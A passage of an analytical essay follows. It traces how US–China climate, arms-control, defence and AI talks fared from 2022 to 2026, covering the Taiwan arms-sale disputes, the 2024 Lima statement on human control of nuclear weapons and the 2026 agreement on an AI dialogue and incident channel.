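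The evidence is indirect, but other details fit. China's Foreign Ministry said before the meeting that it was meant to carry out the consensus Biden and Xi had reached, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Sullivan's remark about urgency also suggests that Chinese leaders saw some value in talking but were in no hurry to reach agreements on safety.

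The AI talks may have had less substance than the comparison with climate suggests. Xie was a veteran climate negotiator, and he and Kerry had planned joint technical work. An America specialist led China's delegation to the AI talks, and the two sides had no joint work to plan. Washington had a diplomatic purpose too, since the White House described open lines of communication on AI as part of "responsibly managing competition".

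If Geopolitechs was right, Beijing had a reason to continue the AI talks while it wanted relations to look stable, even if the talks achieved little. For the same reason, it would find them easy to suspend in a serious quarrel, as it had suspended the climate talks in 2022.

### Arms control talks stop while climate talks continue

Six days after the Geneva meeting, Lai Ching-te took office as president of Taiwan. Beijing considers him a separatist, and on 23 May its forces began two days of exercises around the island, calling them a punishment. Beijing did not announce a suspension of its contacts with Washington, and on 31 May the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, met the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in Singapore.

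This restraint was easier than it would have been after Pelosi's visit, because Lai's inauguration followed a vote in Taiwan rather than an American action. Arms sales, by contrast, are approved by the US executive branch. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists four packages that the Biden administration approved between December 2023 and June 2024, worth just over $1 billion in total. They included $300 million in parts for F-16 fighters and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before striking a target. In April 2024, Congress and Biden also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan.

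On 12 July, China announced countermeasures against six American military companies and five of their executives. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, defended them as a response to the arms sales (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 15, 2024*, 2024). The two governments had held a rare round of talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July, Lin said China had decided to "hold off discussion with the US on a new round" because the arms sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for continuing the talks (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He told Washington to respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions" for dialogue, much as Zhao Lijian had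 demanded "favorable conditions" for climate cooperation in 2021.

Lin gave Beijing's official reason, but Taiwan may not have been the real one. The talks had stalled well before July. AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) notes that neither government had announced another round since November, and that in January a White House official had urged Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing risk. Lin was also answering a question about American accusations that China had refused to meet. China had far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States and was building more, which gave it a separate reason to avoid talks that might lead to limits. Beijing may have refused to talk because of the arms sales, or it may have already refused and then used the sales to justify its decision.

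The State Department's response resembled Kerry's argument about climate. Its spokesman, Matthew Miller, said that China had followed Russia in claiming that arms control "can't proceed when there are other challenges in the bilateral relationship", according to VOA. He said this approach made an arms race more likely. Beijing suspended the talks even though nuclear war is at least as clear a shared danger as climate change.

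The climate talks continued. Podesta had replaced Kerry earlier in the year, and Liu Zhenmin, a former senior United Nations official, had replaced Xie. The new envoys met in Washington on 8 and 9 May. At the end of August, six weeks after Lin's announcement, Sullivan held two days of talks with Wang Yi near Beijing. Wang told him that the United States should "stop arming Taiwan", but they also agreed to continue cooperating on climate change, drugs, law enforcement and the return of migrants, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) records that both sides welcomed Podesta's coming trip to China, which he made in September.

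In November, the American official on the background press call said climate discussions were continuing at COP29, the UN climate conference in Azerbaijan. The official said there had been three joint climate statements in the previous four years. Kerry and Xie had negotiated all three, so Podesta and Liu had continued the talks without producing a joint statement of their own.

The table shows how four contacts fared in 2024.

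| Contact | By the end of May | July to September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control | One round, in November 2023 | China refuses to discuss another | No new round |
| Climate | Envoys meet in Washington | Both governments confirm that cooperation continues; Podesta visits China | Discussions continue at COP29 |
| AI | One meeting, in Geneva | China reports agreement on a second round, without a date | No second round, but Biden and Xi make a statement on nuclear weapons |
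| Defence ministers | Austin and Dong meet in Singapore | No meeting | Dong declines to meet Austin |

Beijing thus treated its contacts with Washington differently during the same dispute over arms sales. A likely reason is that arms control talks and arms sales both concern weapons, so suspending the talks could pass as a fitting response to the sales. Beijing also gave up little, since the talks had produced one meeting and no joint work. The rule sketched for the 2022 suspension would predict the same choice. Stopping the climate talks again would have annoyed many other governments a few months before COP29.

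China still accepted some cooperation on nuclear weapons. The American official said that in 2024, for the first time, both countries notified each other before test launches of intercontinental missiles. Such notices lower the risk that one side will mistake a test for an attack, and they do not require China to discuss the size of its arsenal.

### The defence minister declines to meet

Contact between the defence ministers broke down in November, when both were due at a summit in Laos. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that the Pentagon had offered a meeting and China had declined, citing arms sales to Taiwan. In late October, Washington had announced possible sales of radars worth up to $828 million and air defence systems worth up to $1.16 billion. Together these could be worth almost twice as much as the four packages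 on Liang's list.

Robertson's source for the refusal, a senior American defence official, doubted that China's stated reason was sincere. The official pointed out that China had given several other reasons for breaking off military talks in recent years, including sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit. Beijing may look for excuses, or it may equally be using the same response to different grievances. Either way, it does not seem to have valued the meeting itself very much. Robertson described Dong's post as largely ceremonial, and American officials admitted that such talks accomplish little.

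Beijing refused a prominent meeting between ministers but let practical, lower-level contacts between officers continue despite the same arms sales. In early November, after Washington had announced the October packages, the two militaries held their talks on preventing accidents at sea, which Beijing had cancelled in 2022.

### Why the second AI round never took place

The Chinese account of Sullivan's August visit includes an agreement to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The American account mentions "next steps" on AI safety and risk, but no second round. No second round had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), Xiao called it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without an official AI dialogue.

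Neither government appears to have publicly explained why they did not meet in the last months of Biden's term. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) says only that the "originally scheduled" second round did not go ahead after Trump's return. "Scheduled" seems too strong, since the known agreement had no date.

The evidence is better for the period after January 2025. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that the new administration was "far more laissez-faire" about AI and did not seem very interested. Sullivan had served the other party and helped create the talks, so he had some reason to blame his successors. However, Geopolitechs also described Trump's government as lukewarm about a safety dialogue and said US–China negotiations on AI focused on chip exports and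 computing power.

There are only guesses about why no second round took place between September 2024 and January 2025. Beijing may have seen no point in meeting officials who might soon lose their jobs. It may also have seen little use in another meeting if Washington would not discuss chips. Sullivan believed that Chinese leaders expected the AI talks to take a long time. American and Chinese diplomats were also negotiating a statement on nuclear weapons for the next summit, which may have drawn their attention away from a second round.

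Taiwan is a weaker explanation for the lapse in the AI talks. Beijing cited arms sales to Taiwan when it refused arms control talks in July and the defence ministers' meeting in November. If it was also withholding the AI talks over Taiwan, it had good reason to say so, because Washington cannot respond to a protest it does not know about. Instead, Wang Yi agreed to another round of AI talks in the same meeting where he demanded an end to the arms sales. The AI talks seem to have lapsed because of disagreement over chips, low urgency in Beijing and a change of government in Washington. Keeping the talks separate from Taiwan would not have removed any of these obstacles.

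### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording quoted by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, and stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons. They reached this agreement despite their dispute over Taiwan, which Xi named as one of four "red lines" at the same meeting.

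Sullivan said the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, in part because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, he said, so China had to be willing to differ from Russia in public. When a reporter at the summit reminded him that China had recently refused to sign a Seoul conference document that had similar language on nuclear weapons, he would not explain why Beijing had changed its position. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he replied. "We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

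Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. In terms of the first section's payoff table, this restraint costs each country less (*c*) than it benefits that same country (*b*). A government that keeps humans in charge of its own missiles protects itself from an accidental war, whatever its rival does, so neither side gains by cheating. A promise to slow the development of a profitable or militarily useful AI system would be much harder to make and keep.

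The statement's brevity also left its meaning open. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two sides had agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the published sentence covers only the decision to use them. If an AI system analysing satellite data warned a president of incoming missiles and the president ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision, but the AI's warning may have largely determined it. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries identify the risks at each step in deploying nuclear weapons and deciding to use them, and agree on red lines.

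In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a principle but named nobody to work out what it required. Their senior advisers could negotiate one sentence without a working AI channel, but working out its requirements needed officials who met regularly. The AI delegations had not met since May, and Beijing had refused further arms control talks since July. At the Bali summit two years earlier, by contrast, Kerry and Xie already had a programme of work and needed only permission to resume it.

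Biden had nine weeks left in office. Sullivan hoped the next administration would build on the statement, but told reporters that he was not predicting further steps. When one asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out, he answered, "No, obviously not."

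## 2025 to 2026: Washington ends the climate talks

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time. He told his ambassador to the United Nations to give notice immediately, and to withdraw from any other commitment made under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the Paris Agreement's 1992 parent treaty. He also stopped the payments the United States had promised under the convention. He gave economic reasons in the order, published in the Federal Register as *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (2025), and did not mention China or Taiwan. He said he would put American interests first in any agreement that could "damage or stifle the American economy", and complained that taxpayers' money went to countries that did not need or deserve it.

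Trump declared the withdrawal effective immediately, but the Paris Agreement requires a year's notice. The UN received the American notification on 27 January 2025, so the withdrawal took legal effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

### How the channel closed

Trump's order did not mention the talks with Beijing either. The climate channel closed because the Americans who ran it lost their jobs and nobody replaced them.

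The working group that Kerry and Xie had planned in Glasgow held its second and apparently last meeting in Beijing from 4 to 6 September 2024. Podesta and Liu Zhenmin led it, and discussed how their governments were carrying out their 2030 targets and preparing new ones for 2035 (Gao and Gao, 2024, *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action*). Both sides welcomed the technical exchanges that specialists had begun under the group. Podesta left the White House with Biden four months later.

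In April 2025 the new secretary of state, Marco Rubio, abolished the climate envoy's office that Kerry had led (Schonhardt 2025, *Rubio shutters State Department climate office*). Two days after the announcement, staff at the State Department's Office of Global Change, which managed American participation in climate negotiations, learned that their office would close too. A spokesperson said the office had supported efforts "to hobble the United States" and was "unnecessary" (Schonhardt 2025, *Rubio eliminates office that oversees climate talks*). One official objected that the closure would leave a leadership gap for China to fill. The department later fired the office's last employees, nearly a dozen people, according to EHN's *Trump administration eliminates U.S. climate diplomacy office amid State Department cuts*, a summary of a Washington Post report.

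Neither government appears to have formally dissolved the working group, but Liu has no American counterpart. In 2022, by contrast, Beijing published a list of the contacts it was closing, so the date and the stated reason were public.

Trump went further in January 2026, when he ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies and treaties. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them. They include the climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. They also include bodies that deal with cotton, counterterrorism and the restoration of cultural property, so the order is hard to read as a move against China. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that the UN received notice of the withdrawal from the convention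 on 27 February 2026 and that the exit takes effect a year later. In his first term Trump had left the Paris Agreement but stayed in the convention.

Taiwan played no visible part in how the climate talks ended. Trump had also let the climate dialogue lapse in his first term, years before Pelosi's visit, and Beijing did nothing in 2025 to close the channel. The two governments resumed AI talks in 2026, so Washington had not stopped talking to Beijing in general.

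Kerry's policy of keeping climate separate from other disputes could not have saved the talks, because the new administration objected to the subject itself. The payoff table in the first section assumes that each government values the benefit, *b*, of less warming. A government that puts *b* close to zero only loses by restraint and has nothing to gain from meeting a rival to discuss it.

### Cooperation between California and China

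Some cooperation continued below the national level. In April 2022 California and China's environment ministry renewed a memorandum on climate and the environment, adding work on carbon neutrality and infrastructure that can withstand climate change, according to the California Governor's Office's *California Advances Global Climate Leadership Through Expanded Partnership with China* (2022). They signed it less than four months before Beijing suspended the national talks.

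The memorandum between California and China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment (2022) provides for joint conferences, training and exhibitions. It is voluntary, transfers no money and allows either party to leave on 30 days' notice. Under one clause, neither party's commitments are conditional on reciprocal action by the other. That is close to a written promise to keep climate cooperation separate from other disputes, at least between the two signatories, and Kerry never obtained anything like it from Beijing. The promise was easy to make because the memorandum is not binding and California has no say over arms sales to Taiwan.

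The memorandum had a four-year term, so it expired in April 2026 unless the parties extended it. Other agreements do not depend on it. California signed five more during Newsom's visit to China in October 2023, and two members of his cabinet later travelled to Shanghai, Hong Kong, Guangdong and Hainan to build on them, according to CalEPA's *California leaders visit China to strengthen climate partnerships, advance global climate action*. GO-Biz's *International Diplomacy* lists the Hainan provincial government and Shanghai's environment bureau among California's partners.

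Wang and Bland say such partnerships bypass political gridlock in the two capitals. The partnerships can pass on technical knowledge, but a governor cannot set a national emissions target or negotiate a UN text. They also depend on elections. Newsom, who signed the 2022 memorandum, leaves office in January 2027.

Experts outside government also still work on the relationship. Li Shuo, who studied the Sunnylands Statement for the Asia Society, now directs its China Climate Hub. In *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions*, he urges people to lay the groundwork for a future US–China climate channel while there are no official talks. Unofficial contacts could preserve some of the knowledge that the State Department lost with its staff, but they cannot commit either government to anything.

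### China stays in the UN talks

In March 2025, Liu told the Boao Forum, a conference in southern China, that the American exit had created the "most challenging moment" since climate negotiations began in 1990. He added that "no one country" could stop the move to clean energy, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *China's Envoy Sees Climate Fight Advancing Even Without US* (2025).

That September, Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to between 7 and 10 percent below their peak by 2035, and try to do better. The target covers the whole economy and all greenhouse gases, as China had promised the United States at Sunnylands, even though Washington had ended the talks eight months earlier. The cut was much smaller than many outside analysts had called for, and nobody can know whether Podesta could have obtained a larger one.

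The European Union tried to take America's place. Mathiesen and Weise (2025) write in *With US out of picture, EU tries to fill the climate void* that for decades, China's only meaningful deals to limit its emissions had been with the United States. Chinese and European leaders issued a joint climate statement in July 2025, but Li thinks their lack of a productive relationship limited the results of COP30, held in Belém, Brazil, that November. The conference still produced an agreement, even though no American delegation attended.

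In June 2026, China, the EU and Canada hosted a meeting of ministers in Brussels. Chinese environment minister Huang Runqiu said there that some countries' absence from the UN process would not slow it down, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest.

COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, went worse. On 22 November 2026, at least 32 countries, including Britain and the EU's members, rejected the proposed main agreement, which did not mention fossil fuels. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) points out that reports of a total failure were wrong, because the conference adopted other decisions.

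Accounts of China's part in Antalya differ. Li Gao, who led its delegation, said his team had worked on all 165 agenda items and held more than 50 bilateral ministerial meetings, according to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Can climate diplomacy build on the collapse of COP31?* (2026), described China as keeping a low profile. The accounts could both be true if China was busy but did not try to lead. Before the conference, Li Gao had asked for a "clear political signal" that the low-carbon transition was irreversible, but he also wanted rich countries to cut emissions further and pay more, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026).

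### What the talks had been worth

If the climate talks had driven China's energy policy, progress would probably have slowed when the talks stopped. The table shows the state of the talks and the solar capacity China added each year, using approximate figures from China's National Energy Administration.

| Year | Climate channel | Solar capacity added in China (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Active, with two joint statements | 55 |
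| 2022 | Suspended from August to November | 87 |
| 2023 | Stalled until July, then the Sunnylands Statement | 217 |
| 2024 | Two meetings of the working group | 277 |
| 2025 | Closed by Washington | More than 300 |

The largest jump came in 2023, when Kerry and Xie could not hold a full negotiation for half the year. China's carbon dioxide emissions rose that year as its economy reopened after the pandemic, but were close to flat in both 2024, when the channel was open, and 2025, when it was closed.

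China had commercial reasons to continue. It supplies roughly 80 percent of the world's solar equipment and more than 70 percent of its batteries and electric vehicles, by Li's figures. In 2025 it exported 2.6 million electric vehicles for a record $69.6 billion, according to CFR's *China and Climate January 2026* (2026). Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air estimated that China's clean energy exports from that year, once in use, would avoid 257 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually in developing countries, about as much as France emits. Kerry and Xie never estimated the cuts they expected from their joint work, so the two cannot be compared.

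These figures support the view that the talks mattered little to what China built at home. They are less useful for judging the talks as a whole, because Kerry pressed China on coal and methane, not on making solar panels. He got almost nothing on coal, but China's methane plan and its wider 2035 target both followed promises in the joint statements. China might have adopted both anyway, but it had moved little on these subjects before the envoys met and had less to sell in them than in solar panels.

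The stronger argument for the talks is that they made it easier for other countries to agree, as they probably did before Paris and COP28. When the two largest emitters agree on wording, other governments find it harder to claim that such wording is impossible. Wang and Bland believe that the US and China also saved the 2009 Copenhagen summit from collapse by coordinating to announce their pledges on the same day.

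COP31 in Antalya offers some support for this. James Fletcher, who led the Caribbean countries' negotiators, told Reuters that no party there had "sufficient gravitas" to bring distant positions together. But COP30 reached an agreement without Washington, and recent conferences had produced weak results even when American negotiators attended. In Antalya, oil producers led by Saudi Arabia resisted any mention of fossil fuels, and poorer countries objected to the lack of firm promises of money. A US–China text might have helped with the first dispute but would probably have done little about the second, since Kerry had failed to get China to contribute to climate finance even when the two countries were holding climate talks.

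Li takes a reasonable middle position. He calls diplomacy "no longer the primary driver" of climate action but "still an important supporting force", and expects countries to cut emissions mainly where that helps their economies grow. This implies that the talks were worth more in 2014 than in 2024, because in 2014 clean energy cost more and China had promised less.

In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected about 0.1°C more warming than it had a year earlier, even if countries keep their promises, and blamed the formal American withdrawal, according to Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026). The increase presumably reflects the loss of America's own pledge, and cannot be attributed to the loss of its talks with China. Bruegel's *Convergence, not alignment* (2025) says the withdrawal's direct effect on emissions might be modest but calls the damage to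 credibility "systemic", because other countries may hesitate to make ambitious commitments when the United States can leave twice.

### A longer interruption with a different remedy

The repeated game in the first section helps show why leaving twice matters. There, restraint was worth 1/(1 − δ) to a country that could count on its partner. If the partner has a probability *p* of staying each year, restraint is worth 1/(1 − *p*δ), and cooperation holds only when *p*δ is at least one half. Suppose δ is 0.6, which is enough with a reliable partner. If the partner leaves once every four years on average, *p* is 0.75 and *p*δ falls to 0.45, so a self-interested government does better to cheat now. China has kept building clean energy because doing so is profitable whatever Washington does, but it has less reason to promise sacrifices in return for American promises.

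The table compares the suspension over Taiwan with the closure by Trump's government.

| | Beijing's suspension | Washington's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 | Trump's opposition to climate agreements |
| What remained | Both envoys and their staff | China's envoy, but no American office |
| Length | 101 days until Bali, 346 until full talks | More than 22 months by early December 2026 |
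| What could reverse it | A decision by Xi | A change of American policy, then new staff and Chinese agreement |

Xi could drop his condition in an afternoon because Kerry and Xie had a plan ready. Wang and Bland, writing before the 2024 election, expected the working group and the relationship between Podesta and Liu to sustain cooperation through changes of leadership, but both were gone within months. The technical exchanges might have made Beijing slower to suspend the group again, but they did not protect it from an American government that saw no value in the work.

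How long the talks stay closed depends largely on the American electoral calendar. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, said in Antalya that her party's gains in the midterm elections were a chance to start preparing a return to the Paris Agreement. She did not expect the United States to lead on climate again before a Democratic administration took office in 2029. Only members of the climate convention can join the Paris Agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026), so once the American exit from the convention takes effect in February 2027, a future president will have to rejoin both.

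The United States and China can hold climate talks without either treaty. Biden took office in January 2021, and Kerry was in Shanghai by April. A new president could send an envoy just as quickly, but the envoy would have fewer experienced staff in Washington to draw on, and Chinese officials would be more doubtful. Li expects them to ask how the United States can cut its emissions while shutting out the country that makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries.

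## December 2025 to December 2026: AI talks resume while Taiwan arms sales stay in dispute

On 17 December 2025, the US State Department announced a record package of arms sales to Taiwan, worth up to $11.1 billion. It included medium-range missiles, howitzers and drones (Mistreanu, *State Department announces massive $10 billion arms sale to Taiwan, infuriating China*, 2025). The package was worth nearly two-fifths of all the arms sales to Taiwan that the executive branch had notified to Congress between 2015 and mid-2025, and about ten times the combined value of the four packages over which Beijing refused arms control talks in 2024.

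The price of the sale was more surprising than the equipment. Bloomberg Government's *US Balances Taiwan Backing and China Trade Push With Arms Sale* (2025) reports that Washington had sold Taiwan all but one of the systems before. It presents the sale as a sign that Trump would keep up defence ties with the island while improving trade with China.

### How Beijing answered

On 26 December, China's Foreign Ministry announced sanctions on 20 American companies and 10 of their executives. The sanctions froze any assets they held in China, banned Chinese organisations from dealing with them and barred the executives from the country, as Zhou reported in *China puts sanctions on US defense firms, execs* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China Slaps Symbolic Sanctions on US Firms Over Taiwan Arms Sale* (2025) called the measures largely symbolic and said Beijing had stopped short of a broader escalation.

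The military response was heavier. From 29 to 31 December, Chinese forces held an exercise called Justice Mission 2025 around Taiwan. Reed, Connell and Walberg, in *Creeping Closer*, consider it the most significant of the five rounds of joint exercises around the island since Pelosi's visit. Chinese state media described it as partly a response to the arms sale. Wang Yi condemned the sale while the forces were simulating a blockade of Taiwan's ports, according to JURIST's *China concludes 'Justice Mission' drills after condemning US over $11.1b arms sale* (2026).

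Beijing does not appear to have suspended any standing channel with Washington, and it published nothing like the eight countermeasures of August 2022. But after the December sale it broke off negotiations over a visit to China by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, according to the Financial Times' *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14bn US arms package*. The two sides later discussed a summer visit. The newspaper reported that China signalled in May 2026 that it could not approve one until Trump decided what to do about a further arms package. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *Pentagon official's Beijing visit in doubt over $14 billion US arms package* (2026).

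Colby still had no invitation in August. In a column on a Politico report about the snub, the Chinese commentator Hu Xijin (2026) relayed two explanations. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, blamed the December sale. The other explanation was protocol, since nobody in the Chinese system has a job matching Colby's and recent holders of his post had not visited Beijing on their own. Hu was unsure whether to believe the report, noting that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had gone to Beijing with Trump in May and that the two militaries had a hotline.

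The size of an arms sale is evidently a poor guide to how Beijing will respond. In 2024 it stopped arms control talks over roughly $1 billion in weapons, but after the $11.1 billion package Washington lost little more than a visit by an under-secretary. Beijing may have held back partly because it had fewer active talks to suspend. Washington had already closed the climate channel, and the AI delegations had not met since Geneva in May 2024. Beijing also had more to protect. Trump and Xi had met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 after a damaging trade war, and closing channels would have made a presidential visit to Beijing hard to arrange.

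### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump arrived in Beijing in mid-May. In a closed meeting of more than two hours on 14 May, Xi warned him that disagreement over Taiwan could lead to conflict. Reuters called the warning stark in a report that The Standard carried as *Trump lauds biggest summit as Xi talks tackle trade, Iran* (2026). The two leaders also discussed AI during the visit.

China announced a result first. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, as Geopolitechs pointed out, although Trump and Bessent had both discussed the subject on television.

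Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more definite. He told CNBC that the "two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

Bessent's remarks also suggest why an administration that had shown little interest in AI safety talks in 2025 wanted them in 2026. He described a sudden jump in the abilities of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. A government that worries about criminals or terrorists using such models has a reason to talk to the only other country that can build something close to them. This motive differs from the worry about runaway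 AI that American officials took to Geneva. Bessent also thought America's lead made the talks possible.

The two governments also gave different accounts of the summit. Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. Taiwan was central to the Chinese account, but the White House left it out of its fact sheet, according to The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals*.

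### AI within the trade talks

The May agreement took four months to produce a meeting. In July, Reuters reported that Bessent would lead the American side at AI talks in September. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the talks at most to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a "frontier" model (one of the most capable).

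The preparations continued despite friction over AI itself. The Trump administration had recently pressed Anthropic to disable two of its most advanced models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. It was also considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese models.

The officials met in New York on Sunday, 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent came with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. The Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about economic and trade matters, with one sentence at the end saying that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Bessent had concentrated on creating a line of communication for AI incidents.

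Diplomats and national security officials led the 2024 talks in Geneva. Finance and trade officials have since replaced them, which changes what could interrupt the AI channel. Beijing spared economic contacts in August 2022. If AI is one item on He and Bessent's agenda, Beijing could not cut off the AI talks without damaging a trade relationship it values. In the rule sketched for the 2022 suspension, the government's own loss, L, now includes part of that relationship.

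The arrangement also has drawbacks. The trade talks have often been the most turbulent part of the relationship under Trump, and the truce that keeps them calm runs only until 10 January 2027. A quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt unrelated work on AI risk. The same officials can also trade an AI commitment for a commercial one, which makes a bargain involving chips easier to reach but also makes AI safety more likely to become part of one. Bessent, Greer and He also have a very large agenda, and none of them is a specialist in AI.

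Beijing could also take AI off the agenda without ending the trade talks. The trade talks therefore protect the AI talks only if the two sides treat the subjects as a package, and neither has said that it does.

### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. The next day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The two governments announced an AI agreement that night in separate statements.

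A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". This wording is as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both points. Each government referred to the "next" exchange or round, so they seem to have counted the New York meeting as the first.

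The two sides differed over what to call AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said China had agreed to use his term, but Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence".

The public knows very little about how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a call or what each side would have to tell the other. Neither government has said who would answer, so the comparison some people have made to the Cold War "red telephone" is premature. Calls can also go unanswered even when a line exists, as when Beijing refused to take Austin's call after the balloon incident in February 2023.

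The summit also helped contacts between the two militaries, which most earlier disputes over Taiwan had disrupted first. China's Foreign Ministry said that the countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". A military working group on the same subject held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026).

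### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding, a brief hug and an airport welcome that Xi had not given any other foreign leader. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told him, "we are never going to have a problem". The two leaders stayed friendly despite new disputes over American restrictions on AI chips, and despite the resignation of the head of Nvidia, the main maker of those chips, in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

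Trump said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a point Xi had already made in September.

Bessent made the most specific claim. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in an article of the same title, reported that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. Voice of America noted that no written statement issued after the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*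 (2026) that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

If Bessent described it correctly, the understanding is much broader than the Lima statement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima statement, and China has not confirmed Bessent's account. The word "involved" is also weak, because it applies to an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds as well as to one who spends an hour checking it.

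The table separates what both governments confirmed about AI at each meeting from what only one of them said.

| Meeting | Both governments | United States only | China only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The presidents discussed AI and officials would talk further | A protocol to keep advanced models from non-state actors | A formal agreement on a dialogue between governments |
| New York, 20 September | Officials discussed AI during their trade meetings | Plans for an incident line | No further details |
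| Washington, 24 September | An AI dialogue, with another round due in or by November, and an incident channel | Both countries would say "super intelligence" | AI should stay under human control |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | The presidents discussed AI | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | AI "always under human control"; closer coordination on safety risks |

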